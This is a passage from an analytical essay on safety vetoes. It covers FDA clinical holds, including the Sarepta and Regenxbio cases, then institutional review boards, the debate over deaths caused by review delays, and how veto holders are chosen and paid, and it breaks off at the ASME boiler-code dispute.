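A partial hold can be justified at a lower risk than a full stop. In the earlier example, a full stop costs $20 million and an accident costs $1 billion, so blocking is worthwhile above a risk of 2%. Now suppose that 80% of the possible harm would fall on children, and that stopping only the children's part of the trial costs $4 million. The partial hold removes $800 million of the possible loss, so it is worthwhile above a risk of 0.5% (4 divided by 800). Extending it to everyone costs another $16 million and removes the remaining $200 million, so the extension is worthwhile only above a risk of 8% (16 divided by 200).

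The partial hold is the best choice when the risk is between 0.5% and 8%. At a 2% risk, it costs $8 million, while a full hold costs $20 million and doing nothing costs $20 million on average. The partial hold guards against paralysis because less work stops. It also guards against the veto going unused, because a veto holder who hesitates to stop all the work may be willing to stop part of it. The calculation depends on knowing who is at risk. If the children's reactions are the first sign of a danger to everyone, the partial hold would not prevent most of the harm.

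In fiscal year 2022, about a third of the holds from the FDA's drug centre were partial (121 of 380). Partial holds are more likely in programmes with trials already running, according to Bioprocess Online (2023). A first application often covers just one trial, and if the drug is impure, there may be no safe part of that trial to allow.

### The record since 2013

The best figures on first applications come from fiscal year 2013, when the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 and held 125 of them, or 8.9%, within the first 30 days. FDA researchers read the hold letters and found problems with the trial plan in 67 applications, with product quality in 60, and with the animal safety tests in 39. Many applications had more than one problem.

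Few of these holds were based on a danger already seen in people. Of the 67 applications with faulty trial plans, 62 lacked precautions, such as rules for when to stop giving someone the drug, and only five ignored a known safety concern with the drug or related drugs. Precautions matter a great deal in a first trial. In London in 2006, doctors gave six men a new antibody only minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure. One reason for a hold listed in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* is a plan to dose everyone at once with a drug that could cause a sudden severe reaction.

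The quality problems were often gaps in the paperwork. In 22 of the 60 applications, the sponsor had not included a proper certificate showing what was in the drug, and seven lacked most or all of the manufacturing section. The grounds for a hold do not name manufacturing, but the FDA explained in 1987 that a manufacturing defect would count if it put people at unreasonable risk, and missing records fall under the ground of insufficient information. So in most 2013 holds the FDA raised the same objection as Kelsey, that the evidence was missing, but it also had to say what was missing.

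Companies and academic researchers each submitted roughly half of the applications, and the FDA put similar numbers on hold, 60 from companies and 65 from researchers. It held 11.8% of applications for rare diseases and 8.3% of the others, but with only 25 rare-disease holds, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Within a year, 64 of the 125 applications had come off hold, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). That median excludes the 61 applications that were still on hold or that the sponsor had withdrawn. Across all 125, the median application is the second slowest of those 64, so the typical hold probably lasted most of a year. Rare-disease applications came off hold more often (19 of 25) than the others (45 of 100).

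Later figures on product quality show more academic than commercial holds. In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues found that the drug centre placed holds on 147 commercial and 211 research applications between June 2016 and June 2021 over quality problems that affected safety. Academic laboratories may well have more trouble documenting how they make a drug, but the higher count could also mean that researchers submitted more applications, since Chatterjee and colleagues give no total for each group.

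The total number of holds, including those on trials already running, rose in one centre and fell in the other. Pink Sheet obtained the biologics figures through a freedom of information request.

| Product type | Earlier holds | Holds in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (fiscal years) | 234 in 2018 | 380 | +62% |
| Cell and gene therapies | 147 in 2018 | 70 | −52% |
| Other biological products | 95 in 2020 | 45 | −53% |

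Holds for drugs rose partly because there was more research. The Wall Street Journal found that holds across the agency rose 66% from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose 43%, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2024). On those figures, holds per application rose about 16%. The newspaper also counted 747 holds in 2022, far more than the 495 in the table. The two counts must include different things, so the trends are safer to use than the totals.

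The fall in gene therapy holds is harder to explain by the number of applications, because applications to the office that reviewed these products grew from fewer than 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020. In 2023 two members of Congress complained to the biologics centre that it was holding trials over problems it could have settled by discussion, but the number of holds it issued had already been falling for some time.

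### What a low hold rate can prove

An 8.9% hold rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a veto is good or bad, because it could come from a restrained agency, well-advised sponsors or a weak review. If 10% of applications are unsafe, and reviewers catch 80% of those and wrongly block 1% of the safe ones, they will hold 8.9% of all applications, and nine in ten of their holds will be justified. If instead only 2% are unsafe, and reviewers catch half of those and wrongly block 8% of the safe ones, they will hold 8.8%, and only about one hold in nine will be justified.

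Some evidence suggests that good advice to sponsors reduces holds. RAPS's *Convergence* (2024), a report from a conference of regulatory specialists, reports that Christopher Joneckis, an official at the biologics centre, credited the fall in its holds partly to early meetings with sponsors and new procedures. The regulations stayed the same while holds fell in one centre and rose in the other, so something besides the written grounds affected them. However, Joneckis was describing his own centre's success, and sponsors' growing experience with gene therapies over those years may also have reduced holds.

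A sponsor that expects a hold can withdraw first, so counting holds alone would make the review seem less strict than it was. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* counts holds and withdrawals together for drugs made from plants, and the combined share at first review was about a quarter. Much of the difference from 8.9% is probably because plant extracts are hard to standardise.

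Testing for weak review would require following the trials that the FDA allowed to start and checking whether many of them later hurt people in ways a careful reader could have foreseen from the application. The 2013 figures don't include those outcomes, so they are little help in estimating how many dangerous trials got through. They do show that reviewers objected to specific, fixable defects and that sponsors fixed about half of them within a year, which is more consistent with real scrutiny than with automatic approval.

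### Who pays, and who sees the letter

Holds are hardest on small companies. A large company can move its staff to another drug, but a small one may have only one and must keep paying its staff while it waits. A company that spends $3 million a month would spend about $11 million over the 111-day median. Brown argues in *Minimizing the Fallout from Increasing FDA Clinical Holds* that holds ordered too quickly do particular harm to small and mid-sized biotech companies. He writes for a law firm that presumably wants such companies as clients, but his basic point is sound.

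A company's falling share price is a poor measure of the harm a hold does, because investors are also reacting to the danger that prompted it. Holds can also harm patients outside the trial, though less visibly. The FDA placed a partial hold on a trial of a CytRx cancer drug after a patient who had received the drug on compassionate grounds died. RAPS cited the case to explain why some companies refuse to give unproven drugs to desperate patients.

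The FDA sends the hold letter to the sponsor, and confidentiality rules bar the agency from publishing it. Outsiders learn about a hold mainly when a listed company tells its investors, and the company chooses what to quote. A private company may say nothing. If the defect is in a supplier's confidential file, the biologics centre sends the details to the supplier and tells the sponsor only the general subject.

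This secrecy protects trade secrets, but it makes the written reasons a weaker guard against capture, because nobody outside the agency can compare two letters to see whether the FDA treated similar drugs alike. In 2025 the FDA began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs for sale, with trade secrets removed, which suggests it could do something similar for holds.

### Sarepta and Regenxbio

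In July 2025 the FDA used a hold against the drug company Sarepta and, on the same day, reached the limits of that power. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Two patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June the company had stopped supplying it to such patients. Then a third death came to light, of a 51-year-old man in a trial of a Sarepta gene therapy for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. That therapy used the same type of virus as Elevidys to carry genes into the body.

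On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold, and Sarepta had to comply. The agency also asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first and kept supplying patients who could walk, but agreed three days later. A clinical hold covers only trials. To force Elevidys off the market, the FDA would have had to suspend or revoke the product's licence or order a recall, so it relied on a request, which had no deadline and no formal appeal.

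On 28 July the FDA agreed that shipments could resume for patients who could walk. That November it limited the drug's approval to those patients and added its strongest type of warning, about liver failure. The dispute ended close to the partial stop Sarepta had already made in June. The FDA's broader request still had a reasonable basis, since a third patient had died and nobody yet knew how far the danger extended. During the pause, the FDA examined a boy's death in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys was not the cause. A formal power to pause sales briefly, with written reasons and an expiry date, would have served both sides better than a public argument.

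Regenxbio's case raised the question of when an illness in a patient who received one product should also stop trials of another. In January 2026 the FDA placed clinical holds on trials of two of the company's gene therapies, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome, rare inherited diseases that can damage the brain. A routine scan had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had no symptoms and had received RGX-111 four years earlier. According to Regenxbio (2026), the FDA included RGX-121 because the products, patients and risk were similar.

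The company objected that the therapies were separate, and that none of the more than 30 patients treated with RGX-121 had shown such a problem, some of them after nearly seven years. But there was a plausible mechanism. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*, early tests suggested that the virus carrying the treatment had inserted itself into the child's DNA and that a gene linked to cancer had become overactive. The clean record was reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a serious risk, because even if the true risk were one in 30, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no tumours in 30 patients.

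The January hold came weeks before the FDA was due to decide whether Regenxbio could sell RGX-121. The company's shares fell as much as 30% that morning and ended the day down about 15%, according to Global Genes, a patient group. The FDA then rejected the application. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, reports that the company appealed and that by June the agency had dropped its suggestion of another trial, possibly with a placebo group. That reversal concerned whether the evidence was sufficient for approval and did not address whether the hold had been justified.

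In August the FDA put RGX-121 on hold again. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that scans had found masses on the spines of five patients treated three to six years earlier. The company said that the masses were probably benign and that the patients had no symptoms. Regenxbio had added spine scans to its monitoring after the January hold (PharmTech, 2026), so that hold seems to have led to the scans that found the masses. This is the best argument for stopping early on thin evidence. The finding doesn't show that RGX-121 causes brain tumours, and children with Hunter syndrome can get worse while they wait for treatment.

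Both cases involve one-time treatments that patients can't discontinue. A hold on an ordinary drug protects people already in the trial, because they stop taking the drug, but a hold on a gene therapy protects only people who haven't yet been treated. For those who have, the most useful thing the FDA can require is years of follow-up.

The regulation has hardly changed, but the people and procedures around it have. In March 2025 the Trump administration forced out Peter Marks, the head of the biologics centre, and then cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, saying it would spare the staff who review drugs. Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, left in the week that Elevidys shipments resumed and returned less than two weeks later. In January 2026 the biologics centre dropped a step for notifying senior leaders of holds. The change might protect division directors from political pressure, or it might mean that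 nobody above them notices a bad decision.

Having fewer staff could raise or lower the number of holds. An overloaded reviewer could miss a danger and let the 30 days run out, and the trial would start. But Marks had earlier named workload as one cause of holds, and a reviewer who hasn't finished by day 29 can always find a question that the application doesn't answer. The default protects sponsors from a reviewer who doesn't respond, but it also gives a reviewer who needs more time a reason to order a hold.

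## Keeping the grounds from growing: institutional review boards

In the United States, a trial of a new drug needs approval from an institutional review board, or IRB, as well as permission from the FDA. An IRB is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people before it starts. Unlike the FDA, the board has no deadline, and the study can't begin until the board approves it. Federal rules limit what a board may consider, but boards have come to review a great deal of research that could hardly hurt anyone, and they sometimes object for reasons the rules forbid.

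Review boards began as a response to research abuses. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of unethical research, including a study in which doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients after telling them only that they would receive "some cells". The same year the Public Health Service, a major funder of medical research, required institutions that took its grants to set up review committees. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study. The Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* recounts how government researchers in that study watched black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. In 1974 Congress made review boards a legal requirement. In 1991 most federal agencies that fund research on people adopted a shared set of regulations, known as the Common Rule.

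From the beginning, the boards' scope extended beyond dangerous research. According to the National Academies, the surgeon general told institutions in December 1966 that their committees must review "all investigations that involve human subjects", including those in the behavioural and social sciences. He acknowledged in the same memorandum that much social research involves no personal risk to the people studied.

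### What the Common Rule allows

A board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. To approve it, the board must find that the study minimises the risks to participants, selects them fairly and obtains their informed consent. Where relevant, it must also find that the researchers will monitor safety, protect privacy and take extra care with vulnerable people. The central test is an open standard with no numerical limit. It requires the risks to be "reasonable" in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge gained.

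The rule also explicitly limits the grounds for rejecting a study. In the eCFR text, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs risks. The University of Pennsylvania's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) includes the regulation's own example, the effect of research on public policy. A board may therefore stop a study of prison life because the interviews could expose prisoners to retaliation, but not because the findings might lead to harsher sentences.

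Under *Review by Institution*, section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, university officials may disapprove a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. This protects the board from capture, because a university that wants a large grant has a motive to overrule it. But it also prevents the people best placed to correct a wrongful block from doing so.

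The researcher has few other options. The board must send its decision in writing, as Kutztown University's *Review of Research* sets out, and if it disapproves a study, it must give reasons and let the researcher respond, but the response goes to the same board. The American Association of University Professors knew of no institution with a formal appeal procedure, and pointed out that any appeal would have to go to another review board. A sponsor with a drug trial on hold can at least appeal to more senior FDA officials.

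Some universities have made this rule even stricter. Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* states that a board's decisions are final and that researchers must not contact university officials after a denial. The stated reason is that federal regulations bar the administration from involvement in the process. The regulations actually allow officials to review and reject studies the board has approved, and only forbid them from approving a study without the board's approval.

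### How the grounds grew

People began applying the phrase "mission creep" to review boards largely because of the Illinois White Paper, which C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois published in 2005. They argued that boards had taken on more work than they could do well, and that reviewing harmless interviews left less time for reviewing dangerous trials. They blamed unclear definitions, a system that rewarded paperwork over ethical thought, and exaggerated precautions against shutdowns and lawsuits.

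The definitions determine what reaches the board. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". That covers a drug trial, but it could also cover a historian's interviews with retired steelworkers or a hospital's attempt to learn why its patients miss appointments. Whoever classifies a doubtful case can avoid trouble by calling it research.

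Many universities went further than the definition required. The Common Rule applied only to research that a participating agency funded or regulated, but about 75% of the largest American research institutions had voluntarily extended board review to all their research on people, according to the AAUP. The form on which institutions promise the government that they will follow the rules used to offer this extension as an option. One commentator told IRB Advisor (2017) that the federal office overseeing boards had "put out an invitation to universities" to work out their own arrangements for other research. A university could set up a lighter system, but it would have to defend that system if something went wrong.

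The risk of blame also makes boards more cautious. If a participant dies in a study, investigators will ask who approved it, but when a board delays a useful study by six months, the patients who would have benefited never learn that the study existed. Boards therefore have the same incentives as the cautious reviewer who blocked at a risk of 0.2%.

The government made this imbalance worse when it began punishing whole institutions. Undark (2024), drawing on a book by the physician Simon Whitney, traces the change to 1998, when a congressional subcommittee investigated reports that boards were too overworked to protect people. Federal officials then began suspending institutions' authority to conduct government-funded research. During a suspension, researchers could not recruit participants, and some patients could not get treatment.

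In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the researchers nor the review board had found them. Federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people and criticised the board for not discussing most studies individually at its meetings. The suspension lasted only a few days for some studies, but others had to go through review again.

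University administrators can estimate the expected cost of exempting a study from review. If a university receives $300 million a year for research on people, a five-day stop interrupts about $4 million of work. Suppose that exempting a harmless survey has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to such a stop. The expected cost is then about $4,000, which is probably more than the university would spend on a review. The true chance must be far smaller for an ordinary survey, but nobody knows how small, and the researcher bears most of the burden of the extra review.

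Johns Hopkins soon had another reason to avoid exemptions. Peter Pronovost, a doctor there, had introduced a short checklist for inserting catheters to about a hundred intensive care units in Michigan, and bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. The university's board had treated the project as exempt. In 2007 federal officials decided that it should have had full review, and data collection stopped. They relented early in 2008 after public criticism. Nobody had alleged that the checklist's steps, such as washing hands and cleaning skin, had hurt a patient, so a board watching the affair would have learned that granting an exemption was risky even without a complaint of harm.

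Inspectors also influence boards through what they inspect. They can read minutes and count the members present, but they can't easily tell whether a board thought well about a difficult trial. Gunsalus and colleagues reported in 2006 that three faults made up 62% of the problems the FDA cited at boards: poor or missing written procedures (28%), poor minutes (21%) and the lack of a quorum (13%). Good records are useful, as the Hopkins case showed, but a board that expects an inspection will put more effort into documents than their value to participants justifies.

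The same pressure affects consent forms, since a signature is easy to check later. The AAUP describes a linguist who wanted to study how language develops in a tribe with no writing. The board told the linguist to have the participants read and sign a consent form first.

A board's grounds for refusal also grow when it starts protecting the feelings or reputations of people and organisations. In its report on the rules, the AAUP complained of boards that refused surveys because adults might be "dismayed or embarrassed" by the questions. Chodos and Lee (2015), in *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers*, argue that boards should also review studies of hospitals and clinics where no individual is the subject, because publicity could harm the institutions and their staff. Their concern for employees is reasonable, but a hospital's board would then be judging whether research might embarrass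 its own employer, and could cite safety as a reason to stop it.

### One study, many boards

If boards applied the grounds consistently, they would reach similar decisions about the same study. Researchers running a study at several hospitals could check this, because until recently each hospital's board usually reviewed the study separately.

The most detailed account comes from Lee Green and colleagues (2006), who sought approval for an observational study, with no experimental treatment, at 43 primary care clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or nearly 110 hours per site.

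Most of that effort had no visible effect on safety. About 76% of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required any change to the procedures or substance of the study. The rest mostly wanted different wording in the consent form. Green and colleagues also found that the study didn't qualify for the one exemption it received. If they were right about the risk, one of the 43 boards was too lenient and another was far too strict about the same proposal.

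Other comparisons show similar disagreement but very different delays. McWilliams and colleagues (2003) followed a genetic study through 31 boards, whose estimates of its risk ranged from minimal to high. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) tracked a project on improving hospital care through 14 boards.

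| Study | Boards | Type of review | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 43 | 1 exempt, 10 expedited, 31 full, 1 rejection | Median 286 days |
| McWilliams and colleagues | 31 | 7 expedited, 24 full | Mean 32 days if expedited, 82 if full |
| Patel and colleagues | 14 | 12 expedited, 2 full | Mean 14 days |

The times are not strictly comparable, since the teams may have started counting at different points. Patel and colleagues found that their sites took an average of 45 days to submit an application and only 14 more to get it approved. They suggested that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules had caused the delay before submission. If so, even instant approval by the board would have shortened the 59-day wait by only about a quarter.

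Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the stricter board is wrong. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, discusses an international study that faced much tougher demands in New Zealand than elsewhere. The researchers thought the New Zealand committee was overzealous, but it may have been the only one to notice a real problem. This defence is less convincing for the VA clinics, which belong to one national health system and follow the same federal rules. Local conditions might explain minor differences, such as the telephone number on the consent form, but they can hardly explain why the same study is considered exempt at one clinic and too dangerous at another.

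Inexperience explains some of it. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes a study that 14 sites approved, one of them by expedited review, but that another board called too risky to join. The investigator thought boards rarely saw this type of study and lacked members who understood it.

Published accounts also suffer from selection, because researchers who get quick approval have little reason to write an article about it. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, examined the evidence and concluded that review does impose a burden, but that nobody could validly estimate its size. They made one exception for review of a single study by several local boards, which they found likely to be burdensome.

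### Estimating the deaths from delay

Some critics have tried to estimate how many patients died because ethics review delayed research. A group of Australian doctors led by Christie made one of the simplest estimates. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review had delayed one cancer trial by two months. If all research were delayed that long, a sixth of each year's improvement would come too late, and about 60 people a year would die as a result. The estimate's assumptions are weak, because some of the improvement came from screening or less smoking, and much of the research behind the rest took place outside Australia.

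Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider produced a more elaborate estimate in 2011. They used ISIS-2, a 1980s trial that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on people having heart attacks. British doctors could enrol patients after mentioning to them that they would be part of some research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 177 patients a month, the United States 12, and all other countries together 322. If the United States had matched Britain's monthly figure, the trial would have reached its 17,200 patients about eight months sooner.

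Whitney and Schneider then multiplied four numbers:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in death rate × months of delay × increase in use of the treatment.

About 19,633 Americans a month were eligible for the treatment, which reduced their risk of death by 5.6 percentage points. Its use eventually rose by about 75 percentage points. Over eight months, this comes to about 6,600 deaths. (Whitney and Schneider gave 6,538, presumably because they multiplied before rounding.)

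The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the length of the delay. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, thought six months was a cautious figure, which implies about 4,900 deaths. If American doctors had recruited as many patients per head of population as the British, the delay would have been 20 months and the total about 16,500. But nobody can know how many Americans would have joined with a simpler form. An Italian trial had also already shown in 1986 that the same clot-dissolving drug saved lives, although few American cardiologists had acted on it.

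The estimate also measures delay from a requirement for informed consent rather than from slow review. A board would have had to enforce that requirement even if it answered the same day. Hunter's first objection is that researchers ought to obtain proper consent whether or not a regulation tells them to, so the time it takes should not be attributed to regulation. That is a fair point about consent itself, but it doesn't justify a 1,750-word form. Whitney, in comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short form understood the study better than those who read a long one, and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous. If a shorter form would have informed patients better, at least some of the delay had no ethical purpose.

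ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common illness, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths from late treatment, so multiplying 6,600 by the number of trials in a year would greatly overstate the deaths caused by delay.

Hunter's most interesting objection is that delaying a project doesn't necessarily reduce research. In New South Wales in 2012, an application spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 of them with the committee and 32 with the researchers. The researchers presumably worked on other projects while they waited, so the amount of research stayed about the same. The argument is strong when researchers' time is what limits research, because the hours they save on one project go into another. It is weaker for large trials, where most of the time is spent enrolling patients and then waiting months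 or years for results. If every such trial starts two months late, its results come two months late, however busy the researchers have been.

Whitney makes a much larger claim in his later book. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, he thinks the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Even if the second figure were a hundred times too high, the system would still cause more deaths than it prevents. But the first figure is also a guess, and deaths are not the only harm that boards exist to prevent. The estimates support the view that delay can kill a significant number of people, especially when the delayed trial succeeds against a common disease, though they are too uncertain to give a reliable total for the system.

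### The case for the boards

Defenders of review can point to what happened without it. No board approved the Tuskegee study when it began in 1932, and the doctors who injected cancer cells in the 1960s did not have to explain to outsiders what they planned to tell their patients. In 2016, William Halford, a microbiologist in Illinois, injected people with an experimental live herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without approval from a review board or the FDA. Some participants later complained of side effects. Almost any board would have objected to the plan. Halford avoided review by going abroad, but most researchers can't easily do the same, because they need their university's name, its money and a journal willing to publish them.

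The biggest benefit of review boards may be deterrence. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the consent form is less likely to write a deceptive one. A successful board would then look unnecessary, because its files would contain nothing alarming. But laws, professional training and public attitudes have also changed since the 1960s, so we can't credit boards with preventing every abuse avoided since then.

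There is little direct evidence that ethics review is beneficial. Hunter cites a study of ethics committees' letters to researchers, which found that most of the harms the committees caught were fairly minor. He also concedes that counting these as benefits assumes the committees were right. A Johns Hopkins board reviewed the fatal asthma study and missed the danger, which is an argument for more careful review of risky trials but not for more review of surveys.

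Researchers mostly accept the need for some review. Whitney and colleagues surveyed federally funded investigators in 2008 and found general agreement that people need protection from abusive research, but some called the board system effective and others called it deeply flawed. Only 28 people replied, 14% of those asked, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than how common each view is. In a larger 2006 survey by Keith-Spiegel and colleagues, 886 experienced scientists rated the qualities they wanted in a board and put fair and respectful treatment near the top. This suggests that researchers would tolerate a demanding board more readily if they thought it had listened to them.

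Some defenders also reject comparing deaths at all. As *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* explains, research ethics conventionally protects individuals from exploitation even where mistreating them would benefit many others. On this view, a board should stop researchers from deceiving ten people about a dangerous drug even if the results would save a hundred. The threshold rule can't represent that judgement, because it lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. This is a powerful argument against Tuskegee, but a much weaker defence of a board that spends months on the wording of a form for a study that wrongs nobody.

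Critics disagree about how much of the review system to keep. Schneider attacks the system itself in *The Censor's Hand*, and CBHD, a bioethics centre, summarises his view that boards "were fundamentally misconceived". The Incidental Economist's *Should IRBs be dismantled?* warmly recommends the book. Whitney is less critical of board members, whom he sees as trapped by regulators, lawyers and administrators. The Illinois proposal was for boards to concentrate on dangerous research and leave much of the rest alone. The evidence on variation fits this proposal best, since it shows that a great deal of effort goes into low-risk studies but gives little indication of whether high-risk ones need boards.

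### What the reforms changed

The government proposed an overhaul in 2011 and a detailed set of changes in 2015. One of these changes, according to *Encountering Your IRB 2.0*, would have let researchers decide whether their own work was exempt by answering questions in an online tool and relying on the result. The final rule, which appeared in 2017 and mostly took effect in January 2019, left the tool out.

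It did narrow the boards' jurisdiction in other ways. The new definition of research excludes journalism, oral history, biography and similar activities that focus on particular people. The rule also exempts more surveys and interviews, exempts harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part, and ends compulsory annual review for many low-risk studies. Naming the excluded activities was the best of these changes, because a historian can point to the words "oral history" in the regulation instead of arguing about what counts as generalisable knowledge.

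Exemptions are weaker because someone still has to grant them, and some of the new ones even require a "limited" board review. *What internal medicine attendings talk about at morning report*, for example, is a study of doctors' case discussions at 13 teaching hospitals. The VA's central board decided that the study was exempt from local review because it observed normal teaching. The researchers still went through local exemption procedures at every site, and some sites also required a university exemption. Each step was probably quick, but together they involved more than a dozen offices.

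The other main reform, in force since January 2020, requires most federally funded studies with several American sites to use a single board. It has the most evidence behind it, because repeated local review was the one burden that Silberman and Kahn felt able to identify. Wagner and colleagues (2010) studied a central board that the National Cancer Institute ran for its trials, and found that sites using it got approval about 34 days faster and saved about six hours of staff time per study. But the board cost more to run than it saved, partly because too few hospitals used it.

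A single board changes the pattern of mistakes as well as the workload. Suppose each board has a 1-in-43 chance of wrongly rejecting a study, which was the rate at the VA clinics if that one rejection was wrong. If 43 boards decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrongly rejects the study, but each rejection removes only one site. A single board has a 2.3% chance of wrongly stopping the whole study. The average number of sites lost is the same, but the researchers file 42 fewer applications and don't have to wait for the slowest board.

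Single-board review removes the chance that one of 43 boards notices a danger the rest have missed. That chance matters little for an observational study but rather more for a trial of a drug like hexamethonium. A sponsor who can choose the board may choose a lenient one, particularly among commercial boards that depend on sponsors' fees.

Central review also leaves some work to the hospital, which has to sign an agreement with the central board, such as the VA's memorandum of understanding, and still check its own staff, pharmacy and contracts. These steps could easily take up much of the time saved. In Wagner's study the net gain was real, but the central board was experienced and handled many similar cancer trials, which is close to the best case. A university that acts as the single board for one unfamiliar study has to learn the job for that study alone.

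The reforms have not ended the complaints. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) still argues that the balance between boards and investigators needs restoring. The government was also slow to update the form that institutions sign, waiting until June 2025 to propose removing requirements that predated the new rule. PRIM&R's *Policy Comments* supported that change on behalf of people who work in research ethics.

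### A limit that nobody could enforce

The ban on considering long-range effects should have been the easiest part of the Common Rule to follow, since it is short, includes an example, and has been in the regulations since 1981. In a test reported in 1985, the psychologists Ceci, Peters and Plotkin sent made-up research proposals to 157 university boards. The proposed studies treated participants the same way but differed in political sensitivity, and some were designed to detect discrimination in hiring. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals. The reason they gave most often was the possible political effect of the findings, which is almost exactly what boards are supposed to ignore under the regulation.

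The experiment is old, and a board might be more careful with a colleague's real study. But the boards put the forbidden reason in writing, which suggests they either didn't know the rule or saw no danger in breaking it.

Boards that broke the rule when rejecting a study had little to fear, because everyone with the power to punish them was looking for lax boards. The rejected researcher could complain only to the board that had made the decision. University officials could not approve the study even if they agreed that the board had broken the rule. Federal officials could shut down a university's research if it protected people too little, but a rejected study had no injured participants whose cases could prompt an investigation.

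Better wording would not have solved this, because the ban was already more precise than most of the other grounds. The exclusion of oral history works better mainly because it keeps those studies from reaching the board. When a board does review a study, a limit on the reasons it may use holds only if someone else can read its reasons and reject an improper one.

The Common Rule allows some outside checks on a board's decisions. Section 46.112 applies only to research that the policy covers, so a university could let an official outside the board decide whether a study is exempt. For covered research, it could appoint someone to check whether the board's reasons were permissible. That person could not approve the study, but could ask the board to decide again without the improper reason. A study of hiring discrimination, for example, would go back to the board with an instruction to consider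 only the risk to participants. The board would still make the final decision on safety, so the university could not override it to get a grant.

A determined board could still replace the forbidden reason with a permitted one, such as saying that the questions might distress the employers. The beef hormone dispute suggests asking what evidence supports the new reason, without trying to prove a motive. The harder problem is that researchers may not use the appeal. A scientist who needs the same board's approval for future studies may prefer to change a harmless questionnaire than appeal.

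## Choosing and paying the people who hold the veto

A university can't approve a study that its review board has rejected, but it can still influence the board because it appoints the members and pays the staff. Whoever designs a safety veto has to decide who holds it, who can remove the holders, who pays them and who controls the information they see, and any of these choices can invite capture.

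Insiders, such as a company's own engineers, know the product best and may spot a defect early. But their careers depend on an employer that usually wants to release the product, so they are unlikely to use their veto. Outsiders have less to lose by objecting, but someone from a university may know too little about the product to find anything wrong with it, and someone from a competing company may know plenty but have a financial reason to block it.

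In many industries most of the experts work for the companies, so a committee of experts can have either problem. The alternative is to give seats to different interests, such as manufacturers, customers, insurers and inspectors. Everyone can then see where each member's loyalties lie, but a group that gathers enough votes can use the veto to keep out a competitor. Giving every interest its own veto would make this easier and, by Tsebelis's reasoning, would also make paralysis more likely.

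A committee member will hesitate to stop the chief executive's favourite product if the chief executive can dismiss them, so the power to remove people also tends to leave a veto unused. Public officials face similar pressure from politicians, and other FDA managers must have noticed when the Trump administration forced out Peter Marks. Giving the veto to a separate body offers little protection if the same people run that body and the company, as with OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, whose boards largely overlap.

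A reviewer chosen and paid by the company under review may lose a customer by refusing approval, and so has a reason not to refuse. If a rival pays the reviewer's salary, as often happens on committees of industry volunteers, the greater danger is an unjustified refusal. Control over a committee's information and staff can lead to either wrongful approval or unjustified refusal. A committee that sees only what the product team sends may approve a dangerous product in good faith, and the member who handles its mail may settle a question before the other members hear of it.

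### The boiler committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit whose volunteers write safety codes. Its boiler code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it by 1982, and a product that failed it was hard to sell, so the volunteers who interpreted the code held something close to a veto. One rule required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water got too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

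McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s a new competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, so the boiler didn't shut down whenever the bubbling water dipped for a moment. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

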